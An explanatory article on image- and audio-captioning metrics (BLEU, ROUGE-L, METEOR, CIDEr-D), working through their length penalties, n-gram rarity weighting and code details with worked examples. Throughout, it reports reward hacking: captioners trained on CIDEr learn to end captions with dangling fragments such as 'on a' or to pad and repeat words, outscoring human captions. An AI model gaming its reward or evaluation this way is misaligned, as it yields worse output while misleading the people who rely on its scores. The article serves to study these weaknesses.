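# Length penalties and n-gram weighting in captioning metrics, and how caption generators exploit them

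## What does a captioning metric measure?

Captioning metrics score a machine-written description of an image, video or sound by comparing it with descriptions that people wrote of the same thing. The common metrics give a caption a higher score when it shares more short runs of words with the human descriptions. Researchers rely on them because having people judge thousands of captions is slow and expensive, while a program can score them in seconds.

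An unfinished caption can get a high score. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) list captions from a model trained to raise its score on CIDEr, the most widely used metric for image captions. "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5, and "a person holding a cell phone in a" scored 132.4. All three scores are well above the averages of the two such models they tested, 101.8 and 105.7. In a worked example from the same paper, a caption scores higher with a dangling ending than without it, on both CIDEr and the older metric BLEU.

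### Comparing two sentences

The caption being tested is the candidate, and the human-written captions of the same image are its references. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) collected dozens of sentences about a photograph of a man on a lake for *CIDEr*, the paper that introduced the metric of that name. In an example using two of those sentences, the candidate is "a man fishing in a canoe" and the reference is "a man is fishing in a canoe on a lake".

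An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The candidate has six 1-grams (its single words) and five 2-grams: "a man", "man fishing", "fishing in", "in a" and "a canoe". Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. All six single words do, as do four of the five pairs. The exception is "man fishing", because the reference has "man is fishing". Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate, which here is six of ten single words and four of nine pairs. A short candidate that leaves out uncertain details can therefore have perfect precision and poor recall.

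Cosine similarity combines both directions in one number. It treats each sentence as a list of n-gram counts and measures how closely the proportions in the two lists match. The two sentences' counts for each n-gram are multiplied together, and the sum of these products is divided by the product of the lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts). Sentences with no n-gram in common get 0, and sentences with the same n-grams in the same proportions get 1. For single words in the example, the products add up to 10, the lists have lengths √8 and √16, and the similarity is 0.88.

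Now add the fragment "on a" to the candidate.

| Candidate | Precision, words | Recall, words | Cosine, words | Precision, pairs | Recall, pairs | Cosine, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man fishing in a canoe | 6/6 | 6/10 | 0.88 | 4/5 | 4/9 | 0.60 |
| a man fishing in a canoe on a | 8/8 | 8/10 | 0.94 | 6/7 | 6/9 | 0.76 |

Word precision was already perfect, and every other figure goes up even though the sentence has got worse. This arithmetic is cruder than that of the real metrics, which use several references, adjust for length and, in CIDEr's case, give little weight to common runs such as "on a". But the gain has the same cause in all of them, which is that "on a" occurs in the reference and the calculation doesn't check whether a noun follows it.

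### Four common metrics

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures precision on n-grams, which are runs of one to four words. It credits a repeated n-gram only as many times as it appears in any single reference, and it penalizes output that is shorter than the references. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, wrote that this length penalty "acts like a cheating detector", so BLEU's designers considered evasion from the start.

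ROUGE-L comes from summary evaluation. It is based on the longest sequence of words that the candidate and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and it combines precision and recall, giving recall more weight. In the canoe example, all six words of the candidate would count because the match can skip "is".

METEOR, also a translation metric, first pairs up the words of the two sentences and is more lenient than the others about what counts as a match. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a version in which two words can match if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, and whole phrases can match as paraphrases. The score gives recall more weight than precision and falls when the matches are scattered in many short pieces.

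CIDEr is the only one of the four metrics designed for image captions. It computes the cosine similarity between the candidate and each reference over runs of one to four words, weighting each run by its rarity across the dataset, and then averages over the references. Because of this averaging, a candidate has to resemble most of the references to score well, whereas ROUGE-L and METEOR keep only the best match, so a candidate can score well on them by resembling a single reference.

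### COCO, the usual testing ground

Most of the work on these metrics used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write five captions for each image. Several reference captions are better than one because people describe the same picture differently, as the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) also notes. The team collected 40 captions for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images because earlier work had found that many metrics agree more closely with human judgment when there are more references.

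The caption writers were told to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out the unimportant ones, and write at least eight words. They were also told not to start with "There is", give anyone a proper name, or describe the past or future. Unsurprisingly, the captions look alike. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) reports that COCO captions average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of only 2.2. A captioner that always writes about ten words will therefore usually be close to the references in length, whatever the picture shows.

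COCO's organisers released captions for 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, but kept the test captions private to make overfitting harder. Researchers who wanted their own test set therefore had to take it from the released images. *Phrase-based Image Captioning* (Lebret, Pinheiro and Collobert, 2015) followed a 2014 paper by Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei in taking two sets of 5,000 from the validation images, one for tuning and one for testing. In the version of the split that dos Santos and colleagues describe, the remaining validation images are added to the training set, giving 113,287 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Some papers train only on the original 82,783 images, as Guo and colleagues say they did, so two scores on "the COCO test set" may come from models trained on different amounts of data.

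Researchers score captions for the private test set by submitting them to an online server. To find out what a person would score, Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption per test image and submitted these captions as if a machine had written them. On CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr that the server uses, the human captions scored 0.854 against five references and 0.910 against forty. Captioning papers multiply these figures by 100, so a person scores about 85 or 91 on the scale on which the unfinished clock tower caption scored 160. The maximum on this scale is 1,000, because CIDEr-D includes a factor of ten. On BLEU with sequences of up to four words, the human captions scored only 0.217 against five references, because even people who agree about a picture share few four-word sequences.

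### Consensus

Vedantam and colleagues wanted to measure consensus, by which they meant how similar a caption is to the way most people describe the image. They did not try to measure how good a caption is, which would have meant weighing grammar, accuracy and coverage against each other. They wrote, "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." When the researchers showed people an image with two captions and asked which was better, people often chose the longer one, even when the shorter one was closer to what most writers had produced.

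Each of 48 human sentences about the lake photograph was scored against the other 47, using CIDEr on single words. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" ranked first. "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" ranked last, one place below "A man is rowing a man in a river". Many readers would call the lone fisherman sentence the best of the 48, but CIDEr rewards consensus, and few other people chose those words.

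To test the metric against human judgment, the team built two datasets with 50 descriptions per image, PASCAL-50S with 1,000 photographs and ABSTRACT-50S with 500 clip-art scenes. The team asked writers for descriptions that others would also be likely to give, so the references leaned towards the typical. Judges then saw a reference and two candidate sentences, without the image, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. They were not told what "similar" meant. Three people judged each set of three sentences, and the majority decided. The winner of each pair was the candidate chosen as more similar to most of the 48 references used. A metric's score counted as correct for a pair if it was higher for the winner.

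CIDEr was right on 84% of pairs in both datasets. With five references, as earlier papers had used, simple one-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE reached 76% and 74% on the photographs. But the 84% averages over easy and hard comparisons, and the breakdown for PASCAL-50S, with 1,000 pairs of each kind, is more informative:

| Metric | Two human captions of the image | Human caption of the image and of another image | Human and machine caption | Two machine captions |
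|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to four words | 64.8% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 63.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 66.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 64.4% |
| METEOR | 65.2% | 99.3% | 96.4% | 67.7% |
| CIDEr | 71.8% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 72.2% |

All four metrics can detect a caption that belongs to another picture. To compare captioners, though, researchers mainly need a metric that can rank two machine captions of the same picture. CIDEr was the best of the four at this, but it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the weakest of the four at comparing a human caption with a machine caption.

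Some of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the task, since people make mistakes on it too. The researchers used half of the references to determine the winner of each pair, then had people predict the winners from the other half. People were right on 90% of the photograph pairs and CIDEr on 82%. On the clip-art scenes, the figures were 83% and 82%. CIDEr also matches human judgment more closely when results are averaged over many pairs. When the researchers ranked five captioning systems by how often each beat the others, the human and CIDEr win rates had a correlation of 0.98, though five systems is a small sample for a correlation.

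These results carry over to everyday use on COCO less well than the 84% suggests. That figure depends on 48 references, and COCO normally supplies five. With five references, METEOR did better than CIDEr on the photographs. The study also tested the original CIDEr, whereas the COCO server and most later papers use CIDEr-D. The evidence connecting the two versions is a high rank correlation between their scores (0.94), not a new comparison with human judges. The largest difference from everyday use is that the machine captions came from systems published between 2010 and 2013, before CIDEr existed, so the study tested CIDEr only on captions that nobody had designed to score well on it.

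### A measure and a target

That condition stopped holding once researchers began using the metrics to train captioners as well as to evaluate them. When a metric is used only for evaluation, its mistakes mislead people who read the results table. In training, the captioner generates captions, the metric scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The captioner then produces overrated wording more often, so a flaw that affected only a handful of sentences in evaluation can spread through the whole output.

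Gaming means raising a metric's score in ways that do not improve the caption for a human reader. Chen and colleagues use the word for a sentence that people judge poor but an automatic metric scores highly. Neither sense requires anyone to cheat, because a training procedure that optimizes only the score will find such sentences if they exist. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call this reward hacking. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the reward and gives the example "a little girl holding a cat in a of a".

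Vedantam and colleagues included a section on "gameability" in their paper and designed CIDEr-D to resist padding and repetition. Chen and colleagues warned in 2015 that only experiments with human judges could show whether future captioners were improving or just overfitting to a metric. Three years later, Guo and colleagues submitted a captioner trained on CIDEr to the COCO server. It scored 109.3 against forty references, compared with 91.0 for the human captions, but 72.7% of its captions ended in a fragment.

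## How do the metrics penalise captions of the wrong length?

A score based only on precision favours very short captions, because a few safe words leave few chances for error. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a two-word translation, "of the", for a Chinese sentence whose three reference translations have 16 or 18 words. Both words appear in the references, as does the pair, so the 1-gram and 2-gram precisions are perfect.

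Recall would expose the missing words, but BLEU pools its references, and a good translation needs the wording of only one of them. Suppose the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" has perfect recall over the pooled words, and it is a worse translation than "I always do". BLEU's designers therefore left recall out and multiplied precision by a brevity penalty:

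- 1, if c > r
- exp(1 − r/c), if c ≤ r

Here c is the candidate's length in words and r is the reference's. A candidate as long as the reference keeps its full score, and a candidate half as long keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of its score. If the candidate is "of the" and the reference has 16 words, the multiplier is exp(−7), which is less than a thousandth.

BLEU has no corresponding penalty for long output. Extra words already lower precision if they match no reference or repeat more often than in any reference, so Papineni and colleagues saw no need to penalise length again.

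The penalty can easily outweigh the precision it multiplies. In the earlier canoe example, the six-word candidate has a brevity penalty of 0.51 against the ten-word reference. Adding the fragment "on a" raises it to 0.78. On a version of BLEU that uses only single words and word pairs, the score rises from 0.46 to 0.72. Precision contributes little to that increase, rising only from 0.89 to 0.93.

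### Several references, many captions

When a caption has several references, the metric needs a rule for choosing the reference length r. Papineni and colleagues used the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate, so a 12-word candidate with references of 12, 15 and 17 words receives no penalty. Chen and colleagues adopted the same rule for the COCO server. In the released scoring code, *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation*, a tie goes to the shorter reference, so a nine-word caption with references of eight and ten words counts as long enough.

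The rule is lenient towards short captions. If five references have 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14 words, an eight-word caption receives no penalty because it is as long as the shortest reference. If the rule used the average reference length, 10.6 words, the multiplier would be 0.72.

BLEU's length penalty is also more lenient over a whole test set than over one sentence. The standard form computes a single penalty for the whole set, where c is the total length of the candidates and r is the total of the chosen reference lengths. Papineni and colleagues wanted to allow some freedom in individual sentences, and argued that averaging separate penalties would punish length deviations in short sentences harshly. If two images have ten-word references and their captions have 8 and 12 words, the totals are equal and the penalty is 1. Separate penalties would be 0.78 and 1, averaging 0.89.

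Scoring one sentence at a time causes another problem, because BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words (the fourth root of their product). A sentence without a matching 4-gram therefore scores zero, however good the rest of it is. Researchers who need a score for each sentence usually smooth the precisions, for instance by adding one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams, which gives a score called BLEU+1.

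### Short translations from sentence-level tuning

BLEU+1 has its own bias, which leads systems tuned on it to produce short translations. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) studied this in Arabic–English translation, using programs that adjust a system's settings to raise its score. One program, PRO, compares pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and tunes the system to rank the one with the higher BLEU+1 first. Another, MIRA, normally scores each sentence as part of a running collection, which approximates BLEU over a whole test set.

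The table shows total output length divided by total reference length on the tuning data, averaged over three runs. The NIST data had four references per sentence. The TED talks had one, and the team ran that experiment twice, swapping the tuning and test sets.

| Tuning program and score | NIST | TED talks | TED talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO, BLEU+1 with smoothed penalty | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
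| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA, corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |

PRO and MIRA both produced translations that were up to 5% too short with BLEU+1, but the lengths were almost exactly right with corpus-level BLEU. Most of the bias therefore comes from the score. PRO's selection of training pairs probably contributes too, because its output was shorter than MIRA's on the same score.

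Nakov and colleagues trace the effect partly to the smoothing, which raises precision but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. It also raises precision more for short output. A four-word translation contains one 4-gram, and if it doesn't match, smoothing raises the precision from 0/1 to 1/2. A ten-word translation contains seven, and if none match, smoothing raises the precision only to 1/8. The team also tried adding one word to the reference length to offset this, which recovered most of the missing length in the two TED experiments but only a little over a third of it on NIST. On the swapped TED data, the change also raised test-set BLEU from 26.45 to 27.10.

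The translations also end up short because a score for one sentence contains no information about the total length. If being slightly short lowers the score less than being slightly long, every sentence ends up slightly short, and the differences add up. The short translations scored higher on individual sentences, with average sentence-level BLEU on the NIST tuning data of 46.20 with BLEU+1 and 45.83 with corpus-level BLEU. Removing the cap on the brevity penalty, so that long output earned a bonus, pushed the TED translations to 2–3% over the reference length and lowered their BLEU.

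Nakov and colleagues studied phrase-based translation systems, and they limit their claim to the tuning data, since test sentences can differ in length. But the difficulty they describe is relevant to captioning, where reward-based training also scores each caption separately.

### Recall and long output

METEOR and ROUGE-L can include recall because they compare the candidate with one reference at a time. Both give recall more weight than precision, which favours long captions because recall can only rise as a caption gets longer. ROUGE-L's formula is (1 + β²)RP/(R + β²P), where R is recall, P is precision and β sets the weight of recall. Chen and colleagues give β = 1.2. METEOR uses PR/(αP + (1 − α)R), and *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) sets α to 0.85 for English.

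The incentive is easier to see after substituting the word counts. If all words count equally and METEOR's penalty for scattered matches is left out, the two scores against a single reference become:

- METEOR: matched words ÷ (0.85 × reference length + 0.15 × candidate length)
- ROUGE-L: matched words ÷ (0.59 × reference length + 0.41 × candidate length)

An extra word adds 1 to the numerator of METEOR's fraction if it matches, and only 0.15 to the denominator whether it matches or not. For a caption that scores 0.6, adding a word raises the score on average if its chance of matching is above 9% (0.15 × 0.6). For ROUGE-L the threshold is about 25%. Maximising METEOR would therefore favour adding quite unlikely guesses, though the full metric penalises scattered matches.

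Vedantam and colleagues saw these biases when they used the metrics to rank 48 human descriptions of one photograph. A version of ROUGE that matches single words ranked long, detailed sentences highest. BLEU without its brevity penalty, a version used in some earlier captioning papers, gave high scores to very short sentences.

Denkowski and Lavie tuned an Urdu–English translation system on several versions of METEOR and compared the results with tuning on BLEU. On newswire text, the translation edit rate (the number of corrections needed per 100 reference words) was 72.48 for the system tuned on BLEU and 94.64 for the system tuned on a recall-heavy version of METEOR (α = 0.85). Denkowski and Lavie call such output "pathological translations" and blame biased metrics, giving the weighting of recall over precision as an example. Tuning on a version with α = 0.5 lowered the edit rate to 69.54.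 That version also changed several other weights, and the paper doesn't report output lengths, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage was padding.

### CIDEr-D's three defences

The original CIDEr has no explicit length term. Cosine similarity compares only proportions, so writing "a man fishing in a canoe" twice leaves the similarity for single words unchanged. The similarity for longer n-grams changes only because a few new ones form where the two copies meet.

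Repetition can even raise the score. Suppose a captioner is sure there is a canoe in the picture and wrongly guesses a dog. With all words weighted equally, "canoe dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the ten-word canoe reference. "Canoe canoe dog" gets 0.22, because the correct word now makes up more of the caption. Vedantam and colleagues noticed that CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated the words a captioner was most confident about.

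They made three changes to counter such effects. Vedantam's code repository expands the name of the result, CIDEr-D, as "CIDEr Defended".

CIDEr-D removes stemming, the step that reduced "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" to "fish" before the comparison. With stemming, "a man fish in a canoe" scores as well as "a man fishing in a canoe", so a captioner can ignore grammatical endings without losing points. Without stemming, a word matches only if its ending is also correct.

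Against repetition over long sentences, they multiplied the similarity to each reference by a length factor:

exp(−(c − r)²/2σ²), with σ = 6

The factor is 1 when the candidate and reference are equally long, and it falls along a bell curve as the candidate gets longer or shorter than the reference. A larger σ would make the curve wider and the penalty milder. The paper gives no reason for setting σ to 6.

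A caption generator can get around the length factor by repeating words to which it assigns high probability until the caption reaches the right length. CIDEr-D counters this by clipping, crediting an n-gram only as often as the reference contains it, while still counting the repetitions towards the candidate's total in the denominator. Before the length factor is applied, clipping lowers the score of "canoe canoe dog" from 0.22 to 0.11, below the 0.18 for "canoe dog". BLEU also clips, but it limits each n-gram to its highest count in any single reference, whereas CIDEr-D applies the limit separately for each reference.

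The rank correlation of 0.94 with the original CIDEr means that the changes had little effect on how the metric ranks sentences. This is reassuring for ordinary captions, but it doesn't show that the defences work, because they barely affect captions that weren't written to exploit the metric. Vedantam and colleagues argue from the formula that the new version is more robust, but they report no scores for deliberately padded or repetitive captions.

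### A ten-word reference

The two length penalties behave quite differently. The table shows both for a single reference of ten words, a typical length on COCO.

| Words in the caption | BLEU's brevity penalty | CIDEr-D's length factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.607 |
| 6 | 0.513 | 0.801 |
| 8 | 0.779 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.946 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.801 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.249 |
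| 30 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1 | about 10⁻⁴⁹ |

CIDEr-D penalises short captions much less than BLEU does. With a ten-word reference, an eight-word caption loses 22% on BLEU and about 5% on CIDEr-D. The CIDEr-D loss is still large enough to be worth avoiding, since adding any two words to the caption raises its length factor from 0.946 to 1, a gain of 5.7%.

Whether the padding raises the overall score depends on how it changes the n-gram similarity. If all words had equal weight and none repeated, adding two words that matched nothing to an eight-word caption would lower its single-word similarity by about 11%, more than the 5.7% gained from the length factor. However, CIDEr-D weights n-grams by their rarity, so padding with very common n-grams barely enlarges the denominator, and the caption keeps most of the 5.7%. If the added n-grams also occur in the reference, as "on a" does in the canoe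 example, both the similarity and the length factor increase.

CIDEr-D penalises long captions far more than BLEU does. Unmatched words already dilute the cosine similarity, and the length factor lowers the score further. At 30 words, the factor caps the score at about 0.4% of the maximum. At 100 words, the score is effectively zero, even if the caption is accurate and contains the whole reference. The same caption would still have a word precision of 10% on BLEU.

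CIDEr-D's factor also depends on the difference in word count between the caption and the reference, whereas BLEU's penalty depends on the ratio. BLEU multiplies the score of an 80-word caption with a 100-word reference by 0.779, the same as for 8 words against 10, but the 80-word caption's CIDEr-D factor is 0.004. A later variant, CIDEr-R, uses a penalty based on relative length instead.

With several references, CIDEr-D computes the length factor for each one and averages the resulting scores, so matching the shortest reference doesn't avoid the penalty. For the references of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14 words, the eight-word caption that had no brevity penalty under BLEU has an average length factor of 0.87. A caption of 10 or 11 words has 0.94, the highest for any length. The safest length is therefore near the middle of the references, even if the picture calls for more or fewer words.

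### Length in the released code

The formula in the paper uses sentence length, but the released COCO code counts the caption's 2-grams instead of its words. There is always one fewer 2-gram than there are words, in both the candidate and the reference, so the difference between their lengths is unchanged and the values in the table hold. Punctuation has no effect because the COCO server strips it before scoring.

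Other projects have copied this method, including a captioning toolkit (Lin and Vedantam, *Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider*) and a package for audio captions (aac-metrics, *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d*). A comment in the audio package describes the length as the number of distinct n-grams of all sizes, but the code counts 2-grams, as the other versions do. All three versions keep σ = 6 as the default, so a setting chosen for one-sentence image descriptions now also applies to descriptions of sound.

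In the paper's formula, an n-gram's weight includes its share of all the n-grams in its sentence, which would make the clipping limit depend on sentence length. The code uses plain counts instead, which matches the paper's verbal description of clipping.

The COCO code also labels its result "CIDEr", although it applies both the clipping and the length factor and does no stemming. A paper that reports "CIDEr" from this code is therefore reporting CIDEr-D.

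### Measured effects of length

On COCO, the length factor has little effect on captions that are about as long as those people write. *Length-Controllable Image Captioning* (2020) reports that more than 90% of the reference captions in the test data have 8 to 14 tokens (roughly, words). The paper warns that n-gram metrics can penalise longer captions, and for these it favours SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. *Controlling Length in Image Captioning* (2020) removed the length factor from the version of CIDEr it used to compare captions of different lengths.

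Experiments with video captions show a pattern close to the one in the table. *Fine-grained length controllable video captioning with ordinal embeddings* (2024) describes a captioner that writes to a requested number of words. On the ActivityNet Captions dataset, a target of 5 words lowered BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. A target of 20 words also lowered CIDEr but had less effect on the other three, which have no separate penalty for long output. The paper attributes the drop in CIDEr to changed word frequencies. It doesn't mention CIDEr's length factor, which would produce the same pattern if the scores came from the standard code. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a captioner that writes 20 words instead of 10 also says different things.

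## How do the metrics weight common and rare phrases?

BLEU gives every matched n-gram of a given length the same credit. Against the reference "a man is fishing in a canoe on a lake", the pair "in a" counts as much as "a canoe", although "in a" would fit thousands of other pictures. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the COCO server uses only the number of matching pairs, regardless of which pairs they are.

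CIDEr gives a low weight to n-grams that are common to many images and a high weight to rare ones. Vedantam and colleagues reasoned that the common ones are less informative about any one image.

### Weighting by rarity

The weighting scheme is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which comes from document search. The published weight of an n-gram k in a sentence s is:

g(k, s) = [h(k, s) ÷ H(s)] × ln[N ÷ d(k)]

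- h(k, s) is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence.
- H(s) is the total number of n-grams in the sentence.
- N is the number of images in the dataset.
- d(k) is the number of images for which at least one reference contains the n-gram.

The released code leaves out H(s), so an n-gram that occurs once in a sentence has a weight of ln(N ÷ d). The table gives this weight for a dataset of 5,000 images, the size of the usual COCO test split.

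| Images whose references contain the n-gram | Weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 38.6 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 72.5 |

A match multiplies the n-gram's weight in the caption by its weight in the reference, so the rarity factor is squared. A match on an n-gram found with 100 images therefore adds 32 times as much to the sum as a match on one found with half of all the images.

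Vedantam and colleagues also tested CIDEr without the rarity weights, and its agreement with human judges fell significantly, so the weights help the metric measure consensus. That test used the same comparisons as their main study, so it has the same limits.

Because of the weights, changing one word can change a score a great deal. *Is My Automatic Audio Captioning System So Bad?* (Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier, 2022) gives an example from AudioCaps, a dataset of sounds from YouTube videos. For a recording whose five references all mention a goat, "a woman speaks and a sheep bleats" scored 0.190 on SPIDEr, the average of CIDEr-D and SPICE, while "a woman speaks and a goat bleats" scored 1.259. SPICE cannot exceed 1, so it can account for at most 0.5 of the gain, and at least 0.57 must come from CIDEr-D.

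Rarity is only part of the reason. Changing "sheep" to "goat" replaces seven of the caption's 22 n-grams, and some of the longer new ones, such as "and a goat bleats", also occur in a reference. But Labbé and colleagues also found, across their test data, that the captions scoring highest on SPIDEr had much higher TF-IDF weights than the ones their model considered most probable.

### From weights to a score

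CIDEr calculates a separate cosine similarity for each n-gram length. Write gₙ(c) for the list of weights of all n-grams of length n in the candidate c, and gₙ(sⱼ) for the same list in reference j. With m references, the score for length n is:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ [gₙ(c) · gₙ(sⱼ)] ÷ [‖gₙ(c)‖ × ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖]

As in the earlier canoe example, the dot stands for the sum of the products and the double bars stand for the length of a list, but the lists now hold weights instead of counts. The final score is the plain average over the four lengths:

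CIDEr = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) ÷ 4

Single words can therefore contribute at most a quarter of the score, however rare they are. Vedantam and colleagues tried weighting the four phrase lengths unequally, and also tried using only the best-matching reference instead of averaging across references. Both versions agreed slightly less well with human judgments.

CIDEr-D adds clipping, the length factor and a factor of ten:

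CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) × Σⱼ Lⱼ × [min(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ)) · gₙ(sⱼ)] ÷ [‖gₙ(c)‖ × ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖]

Here Lⱼ is the length factor for reference j. The minimum clips each n-gram's weight in the candidate at its weight in the reference.

### A worked score, with and without "with a"

Take an invented dataset of four images. The first has two references and the others have one each.

- Image 1, reference A: "a dog running with a ball"
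- Image 1, reference B: "a black dog on the grass"
- Image 2: "a man with a dog"
- Image 3: "a plate with a fork"
- Image 4: "two cats on the sofa"

The plain caption for image 1 is "a black dog running", and the padded caption is "a black dog running with a". The next table gives the weight of every n-gram in the two captions and in references A and B, calculated with the rule in the released code.

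| Images with the n-gram | Weight of one occurrence | N-grams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.288 | "a", "with", "with a" |
| 2 of 4 | 0.693 | "dog", "on", "the", "a dog", "on the" |
| 1 of 4 | 1.386 | all others in references A and B |
| none | 1.386 | "black dog running", "a black dog running", "black dog running with" |

The plain caption and reference A share three single words: "a", "dog" and "running". "A" occurs once in the caption and twice in the reference, so it adds 0.288 × 0.575 = 0.166. "Dog" adds 0.693² = 0.480 and "running" adds 1.386² = 1.922, for a total of 2.568. The two lists of weights have lengths 2.099 and 2.177, so the cosine is 2.568 ÷ (2.099 × 2.177) = 0.562.

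The same calculation for the other n-gram lengths, for reference B and for the padded caption gives:

| | Plain, reference A | Padded, reference A | Plain, reference B | Padded, reference B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.562 | 0.594 | 0.511 | 0.493 |
| Two words | 0.318 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.482 |
| Three words | 0 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| Four words | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Average similarity | 0.220 | 0.497 | 0.356 | 0.306 |
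| Length factor | 0.946 | 1 | 0.946 | 1 |
| Similarity × length factor × 10 | 2.08 | 4.97 | 3.37 | 3.06 |

Clipping changes only the single-word similarity, lowering it from 0.509 to 0.493. The padded caption contains "a" twice and reference B contains it once, so only one "a" earns credit.

Averaged over the two references, the CIDEr-D score is 2.73 for the plain caption and 4.02 for the padded one (273 and 402 on the scale that captioning papers use). The padded caption scores 47% higher, even though it is an unfinished sentence. Better matches raise the average similarity by 39%, and the length factor raises the score by a further 5.7%. Because these effects multiply, the exact split of the 1.29-point gain depends on which is applied first, but matches account for 1.07 to 1.14 points and length for only 0.16 to 0.22.

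BLEU also scores the padded caption higher, but for a different reason. If BLEU uses only single words and pairs, both captions have perfect precision because BLEU pools the references. The score rises from 0.61 to 1.00 only because padding removes the brevity penalty.

In CIDEr-D, "with a" itself accounts for only about 2% of the matched weight among the word pairs that the padded caption shares with reference A. "Running with" accounts for 49%, because it joins the fragment to a more specific word and appears in the reference captions of only one image. Longer sequences that span the join, such as "dog running with a", are just as rare.

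Reordering reference A as "with a ball a dog running" shows how much depends on the join. The reference still contains "with a", but no longer directly after "running". Both captions now have a similarity of 0.220 to this reference, because the padded caption's new single-word matches make up for its unmatched word sequences across the join. Only the length factor still favours the padded caption. Against reference B, which doesn't contain "with", the padding lowers the score.

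Adding a common fragment therefore risks only a small penalty because its weight is low, and the score rises most when a reference has the same fragment after the same word. Four images are far too few to show how large the gain would be on COCO, where the weights cover a much wider range.

### Which images supply the frequencies?

An n-gram's weight depends on the set of images used to measure its rarity. The COCO code, *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation*, measures rarity in the references for the images being scored. As Labbé and colleagues note, a caption's score therefore also depends on the references for other images.

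Removing image 4, the one with the cats, from the invented dataset lowers both captions' scores, although the captions and their references stay the same. "A" and "with" now occur in the references for every remaining image, so their weight is 0, while "on" and "the" become as rare as "grass". The plain caption's score falls from 2.73 to 2.50 and the padded caption's from 4.02 to 3.76.

With a single image, every CIDEr n-gram weight is ln(1 ÷ 1) = 0, so every caption scores 0. A user reported this on a PyTorch forum, in the thread *Cider Metrics for image captioning*, after scoring "go down the stairs all the way and stop at the bottom" against an identical reference. The audio package aac-metrics avoids the problem by requiring at least two items. Vedantam's repository recommends using stored frequencies from the COCO validation set when scoring one or a few images.

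Stored frequencies are also convenient in training, where a program scores captions in small batches. The captioning toolkit xmodaler, which includes a version of the scorer by Lin and Vedantam, loads its frequencies from a file instead of computing them from the references it receives. If that file comes from the training images, the weights used in training differ from those used in a test on other images.

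Dataset size also affects the weight of n-grams that no reference contains. They receive the maximum weight, which is 8.5 for a set of 5,000 images and 11.6 for the larger COCO training set of 113,287. An n-gram found in the references for 2% of images weighs 3.9 in both. An unmatched n-gram lengthens the candidate's vector without adding to the match, so an unusual phrase lowers the score more under the larger set.

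More references per image also make n-grams look more common, because an image is counted if the n-gram appears in any of its references. Suppose writers independently use a stock phrase in 5% of captions, regardless of the image. With five references per image, the phrase appears for about 23% of images and has a weight of 1.49. With forty, it appears for 87% and its weight falls to 0.14. CIDEr-D scores against five and forty references therefore differ in their n-gram weights as well as in the number of sentences compared.

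Outside photo captioning, the weights can be uninformative if the n-gram frequencies come from unrelated text. A script for radiology reports, *cider df*, counts n-grams in the training reports, so phrases that are routine in radiology get low weights. A tool from OpenDCAI for evaluating general text uses COCO validation frequencies by default, so it weights phrases in any kind of text by how rare they are in photo captions. Most longer phrases in a legal or medical text would probably be missing from COCO and receive the same maximum weight, so the weights would hardly distinguish routine wording from specific wording.

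### Where the code departs from the formula

Dividing by H(s) makes no difference in the original CIDEr, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator of the cosine equally. It would matter a great deal in CIDEr-D, because it would affect clipping.

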